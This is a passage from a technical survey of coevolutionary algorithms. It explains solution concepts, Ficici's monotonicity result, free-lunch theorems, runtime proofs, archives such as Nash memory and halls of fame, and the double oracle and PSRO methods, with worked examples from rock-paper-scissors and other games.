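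Service (2008) explains in *Co-optimization* that a solution concept determines the form of an answer as well as its quality. The answer may be a single strategy, a set of strategies or a list of probabilities for mixing them. If an algorithm's selection rule doesn't match the intended concept, the algorithm may seem to fail when it is solving a different problem. Service reports that theorists have suggested this mismatch as a cause of common failures in coevolution.

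### Four definitions of the best

Suppose four programs each take three tests, marked out of ten:

| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 10 | 0 | 6.7 | 0 |
| Q | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 |
| R | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.7 | 3 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3.3 | 0 |

The main solution concepts give four different answers:

- **Highest average score:** P. This is one of the most common concepts in coevolution, but it depends on how often each test comes up. If test 3 came up more than half the time, S would win.
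- **Best worst case (maximin):** Q, which never scores below 4.
- **Pareto-optimal set:** P, Q and S. The set contains every program that no other program dominates, meaning does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. Q dominates R. S stays in despite its low average, because no other program does as well on test 3.
- **Nash equilibrium:** an even mixture of P and S. Here one player picks the program and an opponent picks the test. The mixture scores 5 on average whichever test the opponent picks, which is better than Q's guaranteed 4. The protection holds only on average, since any single game can still end in a zero.

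Under a stricter concept, a program is a solution only if it is best on every test. None of these four programs qualifies, and Service notes that many real problems have no such program.

In rock-paper-scissors, the three moves have the same average score and the same worst case. The lecture slide *Solution as Set of Maximal Candidates* gives the Pareto-style solution as the set of all three. Of the four concepts, only the Nash equilibrium specifies how often to play each move.

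### Progress against which opponents

An experimenter can apply any of these concepts to current opponents, all past opponents or all possible opponents, to measure local, historical or global progress respectively. Miconi (2009) argues in *Why Coevolution Doesn't "Work"* that much of the confusion about coevolution comes from treating these three kinds of progress as one. In the rock-paper-scissors loop, every new agent makes local progress, but none makes lasting historical progress.

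Miconi compares mistaking historical progress for global progress to using the training set as a test set. Selection shaped the agents to beat their past opponents, so good results against those opponents may not carry over to others. He finds this error in the standard tools, including Cliff and Miller's plots, Stanley and Miikkulainen's dominance record and the "master tournament", in which champions from different generations all play each other.

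### When a rejected answer comes back

In *Monotonic solution concepts in coevolution*, Ficici (2005) asked whether perfect memory guarantees steady improvement. He imagined an algorithm that stores every behaviour it discovers and periodically reports the best solution so far. The reported solutions improve steadily only if the solution concept is monotonic, meaning that a rejected solution never returns as the algorithm discovers more behaviours. Ficici showed that the Nash equilibrium is monotonic but the solution concept behind the conventional coevolutionary algorithm is not.

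Judging by average score shows how a rejected answer can return. Suppose program A passes tests 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8, program B passes tests 3, 4 and 5, and the algorithm discovers the tests in numerical order:

| Tests discovered | A passes | B passes | Highest average | Pareto-optimal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 2 | 0 | A | A |
| 1–3 | 2 | 1 | A | A and B |
| 1–5 | 2 | 3 | B | A and B |
| 1–8 | 5 | 3 | A | A and B |

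The algorithm replaces A with B and later brings A back, although it forgot nothing and applied its rule correctly. To determine which change was an improvement, Ficici defined a preference between solutions. In Service's statement of it, solution X is preferred to solution Y if every collection of candidates and tests in which Y is a solution is part of a larger collection in which X is a solution. If these eight tests are the only ones, A is preferred to B, because adding the remaining tests always overturns B's lead. The switch to B after five tests was therefore a step backwards. Switching to B and back would look like cycling from the outside, even though there was no nontransitive cycle.

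Choosing the candidate with the best worst-case score has the same weakness. If C scores 6, 3 and 4 on three tests and D scores 5, 5 and 1, C has the higher minimum score after the first test, D after the second, and C again after the third.

The Nash equilibrium avoids this because its standard is fixed. In a symmetric zero-sum game, a mixture of strategies is a solution as long as no known strategy beats it on average. Once the algorithm finds one that does, it stays in memory and continues to beat the mixture, so the mixture can never qualify again. By contrast, whether a program has the highest average or the best worst-case score depends on its rivals' scores, which also change as new tests arrive.

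The Pareto rule keeps both A and B through both changes of leader. After test 3, each has passed a test that the other failed, so no later result can make one dominate the other. But after the first two tests, A dominated B, which had passed neither. An algorithm that deleted B then would have lost the only program that passes tests 3, 4 and 5. Pareto dominance is therefore weak evidence for discarding a program while many tests remain undiscovered, although it is reliable evidence for keeping one.

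### What the guarantee costs

Ficici's algorithm has to store everything it finds for as long as it runs, because deleting even one strategy can break the guarantee. If a rock-paper-scissors player deletes scissors from its memory, always playing paper becomes an acceptable solution again.

The solution can also become very large. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with 101 moves arranged in a circle, where each move beats the next 50, the equilibrium uses all 101. Pareto-optimal sets can grow much faster. Programs that pass exactly half the tests, each in a different combination, never dominate one another. With 10 tests there can be 252 such programs, and with 20 tests, 184,756. Practical algorithms therefore need an archive with rules about what to keep. Oliehoek, de Jong and Vlassis (2006) note in *The Parallel Nash Memory for Asymmetric Games* that one such archive, the Nash Memory,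 guarantees monotonicity for Nash equilibria in symmetric games.

Even with unlimited storage, the monotonicity guarantee applies only to opponents that the algorithm has discovered, so the reported mixture's exploitability in the full game can still rise from one step to the next. The guarantee also does not limit how long the search takes.

### Free lunches

In ordinary search, all algorithms that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well when averaged over every possible scoring function on a finite set of candidates. This result is called the no-free-lunch theorem. A free lunch is an exception, where one algorithm beats another on this average.

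Wolpert and Macready proved in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* that free lunches exist in self-play when the goal is a champion with the best worst case. In their smallest example, the champion has two moves, the opponent has two replies to each, and every payoff is either ½ or 1, so there are 16 possible payoff tables. Suppose that in training, move 1 yielded ½ against one reply and move 2 yielded 1 against one reply. Move 1's worst case is then ½. Move 2's worst case depends on the untried reply and averages ¾ over the four tables that remain possible. A rule that picks move 2 therefore does better on average than one that picks move 1.

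The original theorem doesn't apply here because an even spread of payoff tables produces an uneven spread of worst cases. Both moves have a worst case of ½ in nine of the 16 tables, but both have a worst case of 1 in only one table. An algorithm can also save training games by trying no more replies to a move once one reply has held it below another move's guaranteed minimum. In another example, Wolpert and Macready found that trying every reply to one move gave better results on average than trying one reply to each of many moves.

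In *Free Lunches in Pareto Coevolution*, Service and Tauritz (2009) proved that free lunches also exist when the goal is a Pareto-optimal set. A traditional multi-objective algorithm measures each candidate on every objective, but a coevolutionary algorithm can choose which tests to run and stop comparing two candidates once the results establish how they are related.

For Nash equilibria, the answer can be the opposite. In *No Free Lunch Theorem and Black-Box Complexity Analysis for Adversarial Optimisation*, Lehre and Lin (2024) studied zero-sum games with a single equilibrium in which neither player mixes. They proved that if the class of games includes every reordering of each player's strategies, all algorithms need the same average number of queries to first try an equilibrium strategy for either player, whether or not the algorithm recognises it. Lehre and Lin attribute the contrast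 with the earlier results partly to this way of measuring performance, so the solution concept is not the only reason for it.

These theorems don't show which method will work best on chess or Go, because they average over huge collections of payoff tables. Most of those tables look like random noise, so one strategy's performance doesn't help predict how similar strategies will perform. In real games, similar strategies often get similar results, which a learner can use. Without such structure, search is infeasible for large games. Lehre and Lin also proved that, across the general class of two-player games with a unique equilibrium, the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to the size of the payoff table, which has 2¹⁰⁰ rows if each strategy is a string of 100 bits.

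### How many games coevolution needs

Runtime analysis therefore studies how the number of matches an algorithm needs grows with problem size in particular games with known structure. Polynomial growth, such as *n*² or *n*³, is usually manageable, but exponential growth is not.

According to Benford and Lehre, Lehre provided the first such proof for competitive coevolution, showing that a population-based algorithm approximates the equilibrium of a game called BILINEAR in expected polynomial time. In this nontransitive game, the payoff depends only on how many ones each player's bit string contains. The mutation rate has to be low enough, because above a certain threshold no coevolutionary algorithm can solve the game efficiently.

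*Overcoming Binary Adversarial Optimisation with Competitive Coevolution* (Lehre and Lin, 2024) analyses a game modelled on Hillis's networks and test lists. Designs and tests are both strings of *n* bits, and a design passes a test if it has at least as many ones as the test. The coevolutionary algorithm holds one design and one test. It creates many mutants of the design and keeps one that does best against the current test, then updates the test in the same way against the current design, and repeats. With a low mutation rate and enough mutants per step, it gets close to the optimum, where both strings are all ones, in expected polynomial time. The proof assumes that both strings start as all zeros.

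This game has no nontransitive cycles, so the danger is disengagement. The proof shows that the two sides usually stay close enough to keep overtaking each other. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm that treats the design and test as a single individual needs exponential time. This comparison somewhat overstates coevolution's advantage, because the ordinary algorithm has the wrong solution concept. It counts every pair in which the design passes as equally good, so it would wander among easy tests even if it never made a mistake in selection.

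Other proofs cover games in which cycling is possible. Benford and Lehre describe their earlier proof for a class of symmetric zero-sum games that can be locally nontransitive. No coevolutionary algorithm that keeps only one individual between generations can find optimal strategies efficiently in these games, but an algorithm that keeps a probability distribution over strategies succeeds in polynomial time with high probability.

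They then extended the analysis of this second kind of algorithm to all impartial combinatorial games, such as Nim. Even a version of Nim with seven positions contains three strategies that beat each other in a circle, whoever moves first. The algorithm, UMDA (Univariate Marginal Distribution Algorithm), stores a probability for every move in every position. It draws two complete strategies from these probabilities, plays them against each other and keeps a copy of the winner. After many games, it updates each probability to match how often the winners chose that move. No probability can fall below a set minimum, so strategies still have to cope with moves that have become rare.

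For a game with *n* positions, UMDA very probably finds a perfect strategy within *n*^O(*s*) games, where *s* depends on the structure of the game. For many games *s* stays constant as the game grows, which makes the bound polynomial. Benford and Lehre stress that this is not a practical way to solve such games, because a classical method computes perfect play in time proportional to *n*. The proof is useful because it helps show when coevolution is reliable.

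Benford and Lehre (2025), in *Why Playing Against Diverse and Challenging Opponents Speeds Up Coevolution*, obtained a much tighter bound for a difficult game called Reciprocal LeadingOnes. In each of its *n* rounds, a challenger chooses between two positions and a responder has to find the correct reply. The players swap roles only when the responder makes a mistake, and whoever is the responder at the end wins. A perfect player needs the right reply to all 2*n* positions, but each game visits only half of them.

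UMDA very probably solves this game within about *n*² log³ *n* games, whereas the earlier analysis gave a bound of about *n*⁵ log² *n*. The new bound is nearly the best possible for this algorithm, which needs at least about *n*² log *n* games. Benford and Lehre also added a mutation step that preserves variety where it is still needed by moving the probabilities slightly back towards even odds, mostly in positions where they are not yet close to 0 or 1. In one set of experiments, this step cut the average number of games from about 106,000 to 55,000.

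The opponents also have to be skilled. Benford and Lehre proved that an evolutionary algorithm that tests its players only against uniformly random opponents needs exponential time. Under the rules of the game, a player that replies correctly in the last 20 rounds beats a random opponent in all but about one game in a million, whatever it does earlier. Its results therefore contain almost no information about its play in the earlier rounds, which probably explains the exponential time. Against opponents that have also mastered the last 20 rounds, the earlier rounds decide who wins.

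An algorithm that finds a solution may also lose it. In *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms*, Benford and Lehre (2025) derive limits on mutation below which two coevolving populations, once they contain an equilibrium, very probably retain it for a time that grows exponentially with population size. Populations with too much mutation lose it. Retention matters because the experimenter may not know when the equilibrium has appeared, and Benford and Lehre call deciding when to stop a run and take its output a major open problem. Their guarantees cover strict equilibria, where any deviation makes a player worse off, so they do not apply to the even mixture in rock-paper-scissors.

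## Nash memory, halls of fame and other archives

Limiting mutation helps a population retain a good strategy it has found. An archive protects strategies more directly by storing earlier agents or tests outside the population, so new agents are still measured against them. Its main purpose is to prevent forgetting.

Suppose a population of chess players has learned to defend against an early queen attack. Once opponents stop using the attack, players who know the defence score no better than players who don't. Wang (2017), in *Turing Learning with Nash Memory*, points out that a population can lose such a skill through random variation in which members reproduce, even though nothing selects against it. If the attack returns after the defence is lost, the population has to learn the defence again.

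### Storing past champions

The simplest archive is the hall of fame, which Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew introduced in the 1990s. It stores the best individual of every generation, and new individuals play some of these champions as well as their current opponents. *Co-Evolving a Go-Playing Neural Network* (Lubberts and Miikkulainen, 2001) used one to evolve Go players without an existing Go program as an opponent. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2004) used one to evolve neural networks for a duel between simulated robots. Each network played four strong members of the opposing population and eight randomly chosen past champions.

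A hall of fame gives a strategy more weight the longer it was champion, whether or not it is still a useful test. If a hall for rock-paper-scissors contains 80 rocks, 10 papers and 10 scissors, a newcomer that always plays paper averages 0.7 points per game against it, yet loses every game to scissors. As in fictitious play, the hall can contain all three moves while the newest champion remains easy to beat. Some versions keep only the champions of recent generations, so they can miss a cycle that spans more generations than they keep.

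Stanley and Miikkulainen's dominance tournament is stricter, because it records only champions that beat all earlier entries. They used it to monitor progress in 33 runs of the robot duel, of 500 generations each. It can also serve as a memory, but nontransitive games make entry difficult. In the smallest-difference game, for example, *a* = (1, 6) beats *b* = (4, 5), *b* beats *c* = (2, 4), and *c* beats *a*. A fourth pair, *d* = (3, 7), beats *a* and *c* but loses to *b*, so it cannot enter a record that contains *b*.

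If evolution discovers the four pairs in the order *c*, *b*, *a*, *d*, the tournament records *c* and *b*. It then rejects *a*, which loses to *c*, and *d*, which loses to *b*. Yet *d* has the highest total of the four, and only *a* beats *b*. The rule prevents cycles in the record, but does so by excluding agents that would expose weaknesses in the recorded champions.

### How Nash memory works

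Ficici and Pollack (2003), in *A Game-Theoretic Memory Mechanism for Coevolution*, proposed an archive that can use such agents. Nash memory holds a mixture of past agents and a store of agents that the mixture doesn't currently use. Each update has five steps:

1. Search for new agents that score above zero, on average, against the mixture.
2. Pool these winners with the agents in the mixture and the store.
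3. Fill in the payoff table for the pool and compute its Nash equilibrium.
4. Make the equilibrium the new mixture, and move the agents it doesn't use to the store.
5. If the store is over its size limit, discard some of its agents.

With the four pairs above, and one point for a win, the memory develops as follows:

| New agent | Average score against the old mixture | New mixture | Store |
|---|---|---|---|
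| *c* | – | *c* | Empty |
| *b* | 1 | *b* | *c* |
| *a* | 1 | *a*, *b* and *c*, one third each | Empty |
| *d* | 1/3 | *a*, *b* and *d*, one third each | *c* |

When *a* arrives, *c* returns from the store because it is the only agent in the pool that beats *a*. When *d* arrives, it replaces *c* because *d* beats *c* and does at least as well as *c* against every agent in the pool. The new mixture still beats *c* on average, although *a* alone loses to *c*.

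The equilibrium comes from linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under constraints that are weighted sums. Let *p*ₐ, *p*_b and *p*_c be the probabilities of playing *a*, *b* and *c*. The program looks for the mixture with the highest guaranteed score *v*, subject to:

- Against *a*: *p*_c − *p*_b ≥ *v*
- Against *b*: *p*ₐ − *p*_c ≥ *v*
- Against *c*: *p*_b − *p*ₐ ≥ *v*

The probabilities must also be non-negative and sum to 1. The three left-hand sides add up to zero, so *v* cannot exceed zero, and it reaches zero only when all three probabilities are equal. Real pools are larger, but the program has the same form, with one constraint for each agent.

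### What grows and what limited storage changes

With unlimited storage, the set of stored agents only grows, and the mixture at least ties, on average, with each of them. Any agent that beats the mixture must therefore be new. If each number in the pair game can be any whole number from 0 to 100, there are 10,201 possible pairs, so the memory can update at most 10,201 times. Updates stop only when the search can't find an agent that beats the mixture. If no such agent exists, the mixture is an equilibrium strategy for the whole game. The memory thus applies Ficici's result that the Nash equilibrium is a monotonic solution concept.

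The set of all strategies that the mixture ties or beats doesn't always grow. In the table, *c* beats *a*, but its replacement *b* loses to *a*. This doesn't break the guarantee, because the search hadn't yet found *a*. If it had found *a* while the mixture was just *c*, the memory wouldn't have stored *a*, because *a* loses to *c*. The guarantee therefore covers only the stored agents, which may be fewer than the agents the search has seen.

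Limited storage weakens the guarantee. Without any storage, the memory would discard *c* when *b* replaced it, then replace *b* with *a* and *a* with a rediscovered *c*, and repeat this cycle indefinitely. Storing one agent prevents this cycle, but larger games can need far more storage, and the method provides no way to determine how much.

Which agents the memory discards also matters. Wang lists three policies: drop the agents with the lowest average scores, drop those that have taken part least in recent generations, or drop agents at random, starting with those stored before the update. Average scores can be misleading. In one of Wang's examples, with four options, the option with the lowest total payoff is part of an equilibrium, while an option with a higher total is not part of any.

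### The comparison on the number game

Ficici and Pollack tested their memory on Watson and Pollack's intransitive game, using pairs of numbers up to 100. Each run lasted up to 500 epochs of 30 generations. They held the mixture fixed during each epoch while a population evolved to beat it, so the population faced opponents that didn't change as it learned. The 10 fittest individuals produced 90 offspring. A successful challenger then triggered an update.

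Nash memory outperformed both a conventional hall of fame, made up of the best individuals from successive generations, and the dominance tournament. The result is good evidence that a weighted mixture can preserve useful information that a list of champions loses, because the game has many cycles and the experimenters knew what perfect play looked like.

The test also favoured Nash memory in other ways. A contest between two pairs of numbers takes almost no time and always has the same result. Adding one agent to a pool of 100 takes 100 new contests, which would take a lot of computation if each were a long game that had to be repeated many times to estimate a win rate. Errors in those estimates could also admit agents that don't beat the mixture. No pair beats (100, 100), so a single agent is enough for perfect play in this game. The mixture helps the search reach that pair, but the experiment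 doesn't test whether the memory can find and hold a large equilibrium mixture.

### Games with two different roles

Nash memory assumes that both players choose from the same strategies, which rules out contests between attackers and defenders, or between the first and second player in poker. One workaround is to combine a strategy for each role into a single agent. But the memory then can't raise the probability of a good first-player strategy without also raising the probability of whichever second-player strategy is paired with it.

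Oliehoek and colleagues solved this with Parallel Nash Memory, which keeps a separate mixture and store for each role. Each update computes an equilibrium between the two pools, so the roles can have different numbers of agents and different probabilities. With enough storage, each mixture secures at least the equilibrium payoff against every stored opponent. The earlier *Coevolutionary Nash in Poker Games* (Oliehoek, Vlassis and de Jong, 2005) combined best responses with linear programming in a similar way and approximated the equilibrium in relatively few iterations.

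Wang found a gap in the test for when to update the memory. The original test adds up how much the two new strategies gain against the current mixtures, and the memory updates if the sum is positive. Suppose the first player's new strategy gains 1 point over the equilibrium payoff, while the second player's loses 2. The sum is −1, so the memory wouldn't update, even though the first player's new strategy exposes a weakness in the second player's mixture. Testing each role separately fixes this. The original experiments were unaffected because their search returned best responses, which never do worse than the current mixture.

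Best responses can rarely be found when the agents are neural networks. *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (2019) applies Parallel Nash Memory to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial data and another tries to tell it from real data. The method converges to a "resource-bounded" equilibrium, where neither side can find an improvement with the computing power it has, though a stronger search might still find one. Its solutions were less exploitable than those of standard adversarial training.

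Outside zero-sum games, an equilibrium is harder to use because a game can have several with different payoffs. Wang extended Nash memory to such games and tested it on a method for inferring the rules behind an agent's behaviour. In this method, candidate models compete against classifiers that try to distinguish their behaviour from that of the agents under study. In the main experiment, the models had to recover four wheel-speed settings that make simulated robots gather in a cluster. Wang reports that the memory cut computing time by 35.4%.

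### Archives that also store tests

Many coevolutionary problems call for a set of solutions with different strengths instead of a mixture. Edwin de Jong, who also worked on Parallel Nash Memory, developed three archives for problems in which candidates try to pass tests. They differ mainly in what they keep:

| Archive | Candidates it keeps | Tests it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| IPCA (Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive) | Those that no other candidate dominates, with one copy of each set of results | Every test that has helped show a new candidate to be worth keeping |
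| LAPCA (Layered Pareto-Coevolution Archive) | Those in the first few Pareto layers | Tests that separate candidates in the same layer or in neighbouring layers |
| MaxSolve | A fixed number of those that pass the most tests | Tests that at least one of these candidates passes |

IPCA evaluates new candidates and new tests together. Suppose the archive holds one test and a candidate that passes it, and a new candidate fails that test. IPCA would reject the new candidate on that test alone. But if a new test arrives at the same time and only the new candidate passes it, IPCA stores both the new candidate and the new test.

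IPCA discards dominated candidates but never discards a test, so for every candidate it once held, it still holds one that does at least as well on all the tests stored at that time. However, the collection of tests can grow throughout the run, and each new candidate must be evaluated on all of them.

LAPCA gives up this guarantee to save space. Its first layer contains the candidates that no other dominates. The second contains those that are undominated once the first layer is removed, and so on. The experimenter chooses how many layers to keep. Older layers preserve tests that separate weaker candidates, which helps to detect a return to earlier behaviour. The archive can still become large because the size of each layer is not limited.

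MaxSolve instead aims to find the candidate that passes the most tests. It keeps the tests its best candidate passes, so the best candidate's count never falls from one update to the next. This is compatible with Ficici's finding that a program with the highest average can lose its place and later regain it, because the winning count can rise with each change even when an earlier winner returns. MaxSolve also discards tests that none of its remaining candidates pass, which saves effort on impossible tests but can erase the evidence that a discarded candidate had a rare skill.

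Researchers have combined these ideas with other learning methods. Szubert's *Coevolutionary Reinforcement Learning and its Application to Othello* (2009) adds archives to a system that alternates between coevolution and learning from individual games. *Hall of Fame in Coevolutionary Algorithm for Stackelberg Security Games* (2024) keeps one hall of fame for attackers and another for defenders. After every generation, it computes an equilibrium between the current populations and adds each side's equilibrium strategy to its hall. This equilibrium does not protect against older strategies, so later individuals must also play every strategy in the opposing hall.

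### One stable opponent

A large archive may be unnecessary if a single opponent stays the same long enough to give selection a consistent direction. *Marker Gene Method* (Shi, Li and Xie, 2025) gives each population such an opponent, called a marker. An individual's fitness is a weighted average of its score against the marker and its average score against a sample of current opponents. The score against the marker starts with 90% of the weight. This weight can fall towards 50% once the individual does well enough against the marker but is still doing badly against the sample.

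The marker changes only when the population has performed well for several generations in a row, and its replacement must also have survived for several generations. These requirements stop brief changes among the opponents from repeatedly redirecting evolution. In the rock-paper-scissors experiment, both thresholds were five generations.

That experiment used two populations of 100 players, each defined by its probabilities of choosing rock, paper and scissors. Over 1,000 generations, the populations' average strategies settled close to the even mixture. Without the marker, they kept cycling, and adding a hall of fame didn't stop this. But the average strategy is a weak measure of how exploitable individual players are. A population of equal numbers of pure rock, paper and scissors players would score perfectly, even though each player would be completely exploitable.

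Shi and colleagues also tested a later version that draws its markers at random from an archive of past agents, so the "single opponent" depends on something close to a hall of fame. They compared it with several other methods over 30 runs per game. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, fictitious play ended closest to equilibrium. In a version with 100 moves, only the marker method clearly converged. With 1,000 moves, PSRO, which repeatedly adds a best response to a mixture of the agents found so far, ended about ten times closer to equilibrium than the marker method.

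The 100-move result is the best evidence for the marker method, but it doesn't show that the game defeats fictitious play, which is guaranteed to converge there eventually. Fictitious play's runs took about 4 seconds, compared with 49 for the marker method. Shi and colleagues' stability proof applies only near an equilibrium and under simplified conditions, so it doesn't guarantee that a population will reach one.

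Not all the successes depended on the marker, either. In a stag hunt, where two players do best by cooperating but risk getting nothing if only one tries, the full method found the better equilibrium in all 30 runs, and so did a version without the marker and its control system.

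## Policy-space response oracles

Nash memory (Ficici and Pollack, 2003) improves only when its search finds an agent that beats the current mixture. In the same year, McMahan, Gordon and Blum published a closely related method for robot planning, in which the search always returns a best response. In *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, they studied a robot that has to cross a building monitored by an adversary with hidden sensors. The robot picks a route and the adversary picks where to put the sensors, and neither sees the other's choice.

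There are far too many routes to list in a payoff table. But for any fixed mixture of sensor placements, a standard route-planning algorithm quickly finds the robot's best route. A procedure that returns a best response in this way is called an oracle. The double oracle algorithm uses one for each player:

1. Restrict both players to the strategies found so far, and compute a Nash equilibrium of this small game.
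2. For each player, find a best response to the other's equilibrium mixture, searching all the strategies in the full game.
3. Add these responses to the small game and repeat, stopping when neither response is new.

Like Nash memory with unlimited storage, the algorithm must eventually stop if the number of strategies is finite. Because its oracles always find a best response, it ends at an equilibrium of the full game. The two best responses also give a running estimate of the remaining error, because one shows the lowest cost the robot could hope for and the other shows the highest cost it might incur.

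McMahan and colleagues compared the double oracle with solving the whole game by linear programming. On a map of 54 by 45 cells with 32 possible sensor placements, the double oracle took 1.9 seconds and the linear program took 56.8. On a map of 135 by 113 cells with 92 placements, the double oracle took 18.3 seconds over 30 rounds, while the linear program took almost two and a half hours, although it was running short of memory at that size.

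The algorithm saves work only when most strategies are irrelevant. In rock-paper-scissors, it needs all three moves. Bighashdel and colleagues report that in some games with many steps and hidden information, the number of rounds can grow exponentially, depending on how the algorithm breaks ties.

### From exact answers to trained agents

No exact oracle exists for most games that interest AI researchers. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with reinforcement learning, which improves a neural network by trial and error. An agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy, so they named the method policy-space response oracles (PSRO). It works as follows:

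1. Start each player with one agent that moves at random, and play games to estimate the payoff table.
2. Use the table to choose a mixture over the stored agents.
3. Train a new agent for each player, drawing its opponent in every training game from the other player's mixture.
4. Store the new agents, play the missing pairings to enlarge the table, and return to step 2.

The stored agents don't change while a new one trains, which turns a contest between learners into an ordinary problem with a single learner. The rule in step 2 determines what kind of self-play this is. With an exact oracle, a single shared population and rock as the first agent, three rules give the following results in rock-paper-scissors:

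| Mixture to train against | Method it recovers | Agents in order |
|---|---|---|
| All weight on the newest agent | Naive self-play | Rock, paper, scissors, rock, and so on forever |
| Equal weight on every agent, counting repeats | Fictitious play | Rock, three papers, six scissors, nine rocks, and so on |
| Nash equilibrium of the table | Double oracle | Rock, paper, scissors, then stop |

Lanctot and colleagues saw drawbacks in the last two rules. Fictitious play gives weight to stored agents regardless of how good they are. Equilibrium opponents may never lead the game into certain situations, so the new agent doesn't learn to handle those situations. As a compromise, they gave every stored agent at least a small chance of being the opponent.

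### Agents that fit their training partners

In the same paper, Lanctot and colleagues measured how badly agents can do with new partners after learning with only one. They trained pairs of agents together, with each agent treating the other as part of its environment. They then repeated the training, changing only the random seed, and paired agents from different runs. They called the agents' dependence on their original partners "joint policy correlation" and measured it as the share of reward lost when agents played with partners from other runs.

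The main test was laser tag in a grid world, where each agent saw only part of the map and scored a point for tagging the other twice. On the smallest of three maps, pairs of agents that had trained together averaged a combined 30.4 points, compared with 20.0 for pairs that had not, a loss of 34%. On the largest map, the total fell from 20.2 to 5.7, a loss of 72%. In two other tasks, collecting apples and reaching a destination, the loss was at most about 2%, presumably because the agents had little need to react to each other.

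Training against a population reduced the problem. To save time, Lanctot and colleagues used a parallel approximation of PSRO called deep cognitive hierarchies (DCH). It fixes the number of levels in advance and trains them all at once, each against a mixture of the levels below. With ten levels, the loss was 5.5% on the smallest map and 15.0% on the largest. On the largest map, the loss was 15.6% with five levels and 24.6% with three.

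These numbers show that an agent's skill can depend heavily on having a familiar partner, but not how easily an unfamiliar opponent could beat it. A tagged agent lost no points, and the measure added both agents' scores together, so it fell when the two made fewer tags in total.

A test on Leduc poker, a two-player game with six cards, came closer to measuring exploitability. PSRO and DCH improved faster at first than a neural-network version of fictitious play, but fictitious play eventually became less exploitable. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that it learned a more accurate average strategy for situations late in a hand, whereas PSRO mixes only between complete agents. PSRO and DCH did win more against a fixed set of opponents.

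### Getting worse before getting better

PSRO inherits the double oracle's guarantee of eventual convergence, but few large training runs last long enough to converge. If a run stops before then, its final mixture may be more exploitable than the agent it started with.

A symmetric game with three strategies is enough to show this. B beats A by 1 point, C beats B by 10, and A beats C by 1. Suppose the double oracle starts with only A:

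- **A alone:** The best response is B, which wins 1 point, so exploitability is 1.
- **A and B:** B beats A, so the equilibrium of the small game puts all its weight on B. C beats B by 10, so exploitability is 10.
- **A, B and C:** The equilibrium plays A with probability 10/12, and B and C with probability 1/12 each. Every reply earns zero on average, so exploitability is 0.

B gets so little weight in the final mixture because it is so vulnerable to C. Against C, the mixture wins 1 point with probability 10/12 and loses 10 points with probability 1/12, so its expected score is zero. In the second round the algorithm can't account for this, because its table doesn't contain C.

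In *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022) constructed a game with nine strategies in which the double oracle's exploitability rises in every round except the last.

The remedy is for each player to choose the mixture of stored agents that loses least to an opponent who may use any strategy in the full game. In the example, let the player use A with probability *p* and B otherwise. An opponent playing B earns *p*, and one playing C earns 10(1 − *p*) − *p*. The player minimizes the larger of these by making them equal, at *p* = 10/12. Exploitability is then 10/12, or about 0.83, so it goes from 1 to 0.83 to 0 over the run.

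In the exact version of this method, exploitability can never rise, because a larger population can always reproduce the previous mixture. But it can stop falling. B and C are equally good responses to the second mixture, and B is already in the population. If the oracle keeps returning B, exploitability stays at 0.83, so the algorithm must require a new response.

Solving a game against every possible opponent is impractical when the game is large. Anytime PSRO therefore trains one opponent continuously against the mixture, while the mixture shifts towards the stored agents that do best against that opponent. This loses the strict guarantee, because a partly trained opponent may fail to exploit a weakness. In a test game with continuous actions, ordinary PSRO took about 5 million training games to become less exploitable than its random starting point, while Anytime PSRO stayed below that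 level throughout. In Leduc poker with neural networks, the two methods performed similarly overall, but Anytime PSRO fluctuated much less.

*Self-Play PSRO* (2022) extends the method by adding two agents per round. One of them is the average of a strategy that keeps learning during the round. Bighashdel and colleagues report that this improved performance.

They also relay an objection to the original argument for Anytime PSRO. The least exploitable mixture of a growing population can't get worse, whichever mixture the agents trained against. In the example, an ordinary double oracle could also stop after the second round and output A with probability 10/12, if someone computed that mixture. Choosing what to output is therefore a separate problem from choosing what to train against, and steady improvement in the output doesn't prove that the training opponents were well chosen.

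### Comparing populations and rewarding strengths

When there is no best agent, it makes more sense to compare whole populations. Balduzzi and colleagues defined relative population performance as the payoff between two populations when each plays its best mixture against the other. Given a table **A** with one population's agents as rows and the other's as columns, it equals

*v* = **p**ᵀ**Aq**

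where **p** and **q** are the two sides' equilibrium mixtures. If one population contains rock, paper and scissors and the other only rock and paper, the first should play paper two thirds of the time and scissors one third. It then averages at least 1/3 of a point per game.

In a transitive game, the measure compares the best agent on each side. Adding an agent never lowers a population's performance against any other population, so growing the population is a sensible goal even when individual agents beat one another in a cycle.

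However, the measure doesn't capture how well a population exploits weak play. For example, mild versions of rock, paper and scissors might win their favorable matchups only slightly more often than they lose them. An even mixture of these ties, on average, with an even mixture of the full-strength versions, so the two populations perform equally well. But against an opponent who always plays rock, full-strength paper wins far more often than mild paper. Nothing in ordinary PSRO steers the search toward the stronger versions, because no strategy beats the mild mixture.

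Balduzzi and colleagues' solution was the rectified Nash response. Each agent with a positive weight in the equilibrium produces a new agent, which trains only against the equilibrium opponents that its parent beats or ties with. For example, rock would train against rock and scissors but not paper. This encourages agents to become more extreme versions of themselves. Training rock against paper would instead make it more like scissors, and the population less varied.

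Experiments with rectified Nash used two games with many cycles. In Colonel Blotto, players divided ten coins among three areas and tried to win the most areas. In a version of Lotto, they positioned servers to attract customers. With the same number of oracle calls, rectified Nash produced populations that outperformed those from self-play, fictitious play and ordinary PSRO.

Self-play came last when only its final agent counted, but when Balduzzi and colleagues kept all its past agents, it slightly outperformed both fictitious play and ordinary PSRO in Blotto. At least in that game, much of self-play's disadvantage came from discarding its earlier agents.

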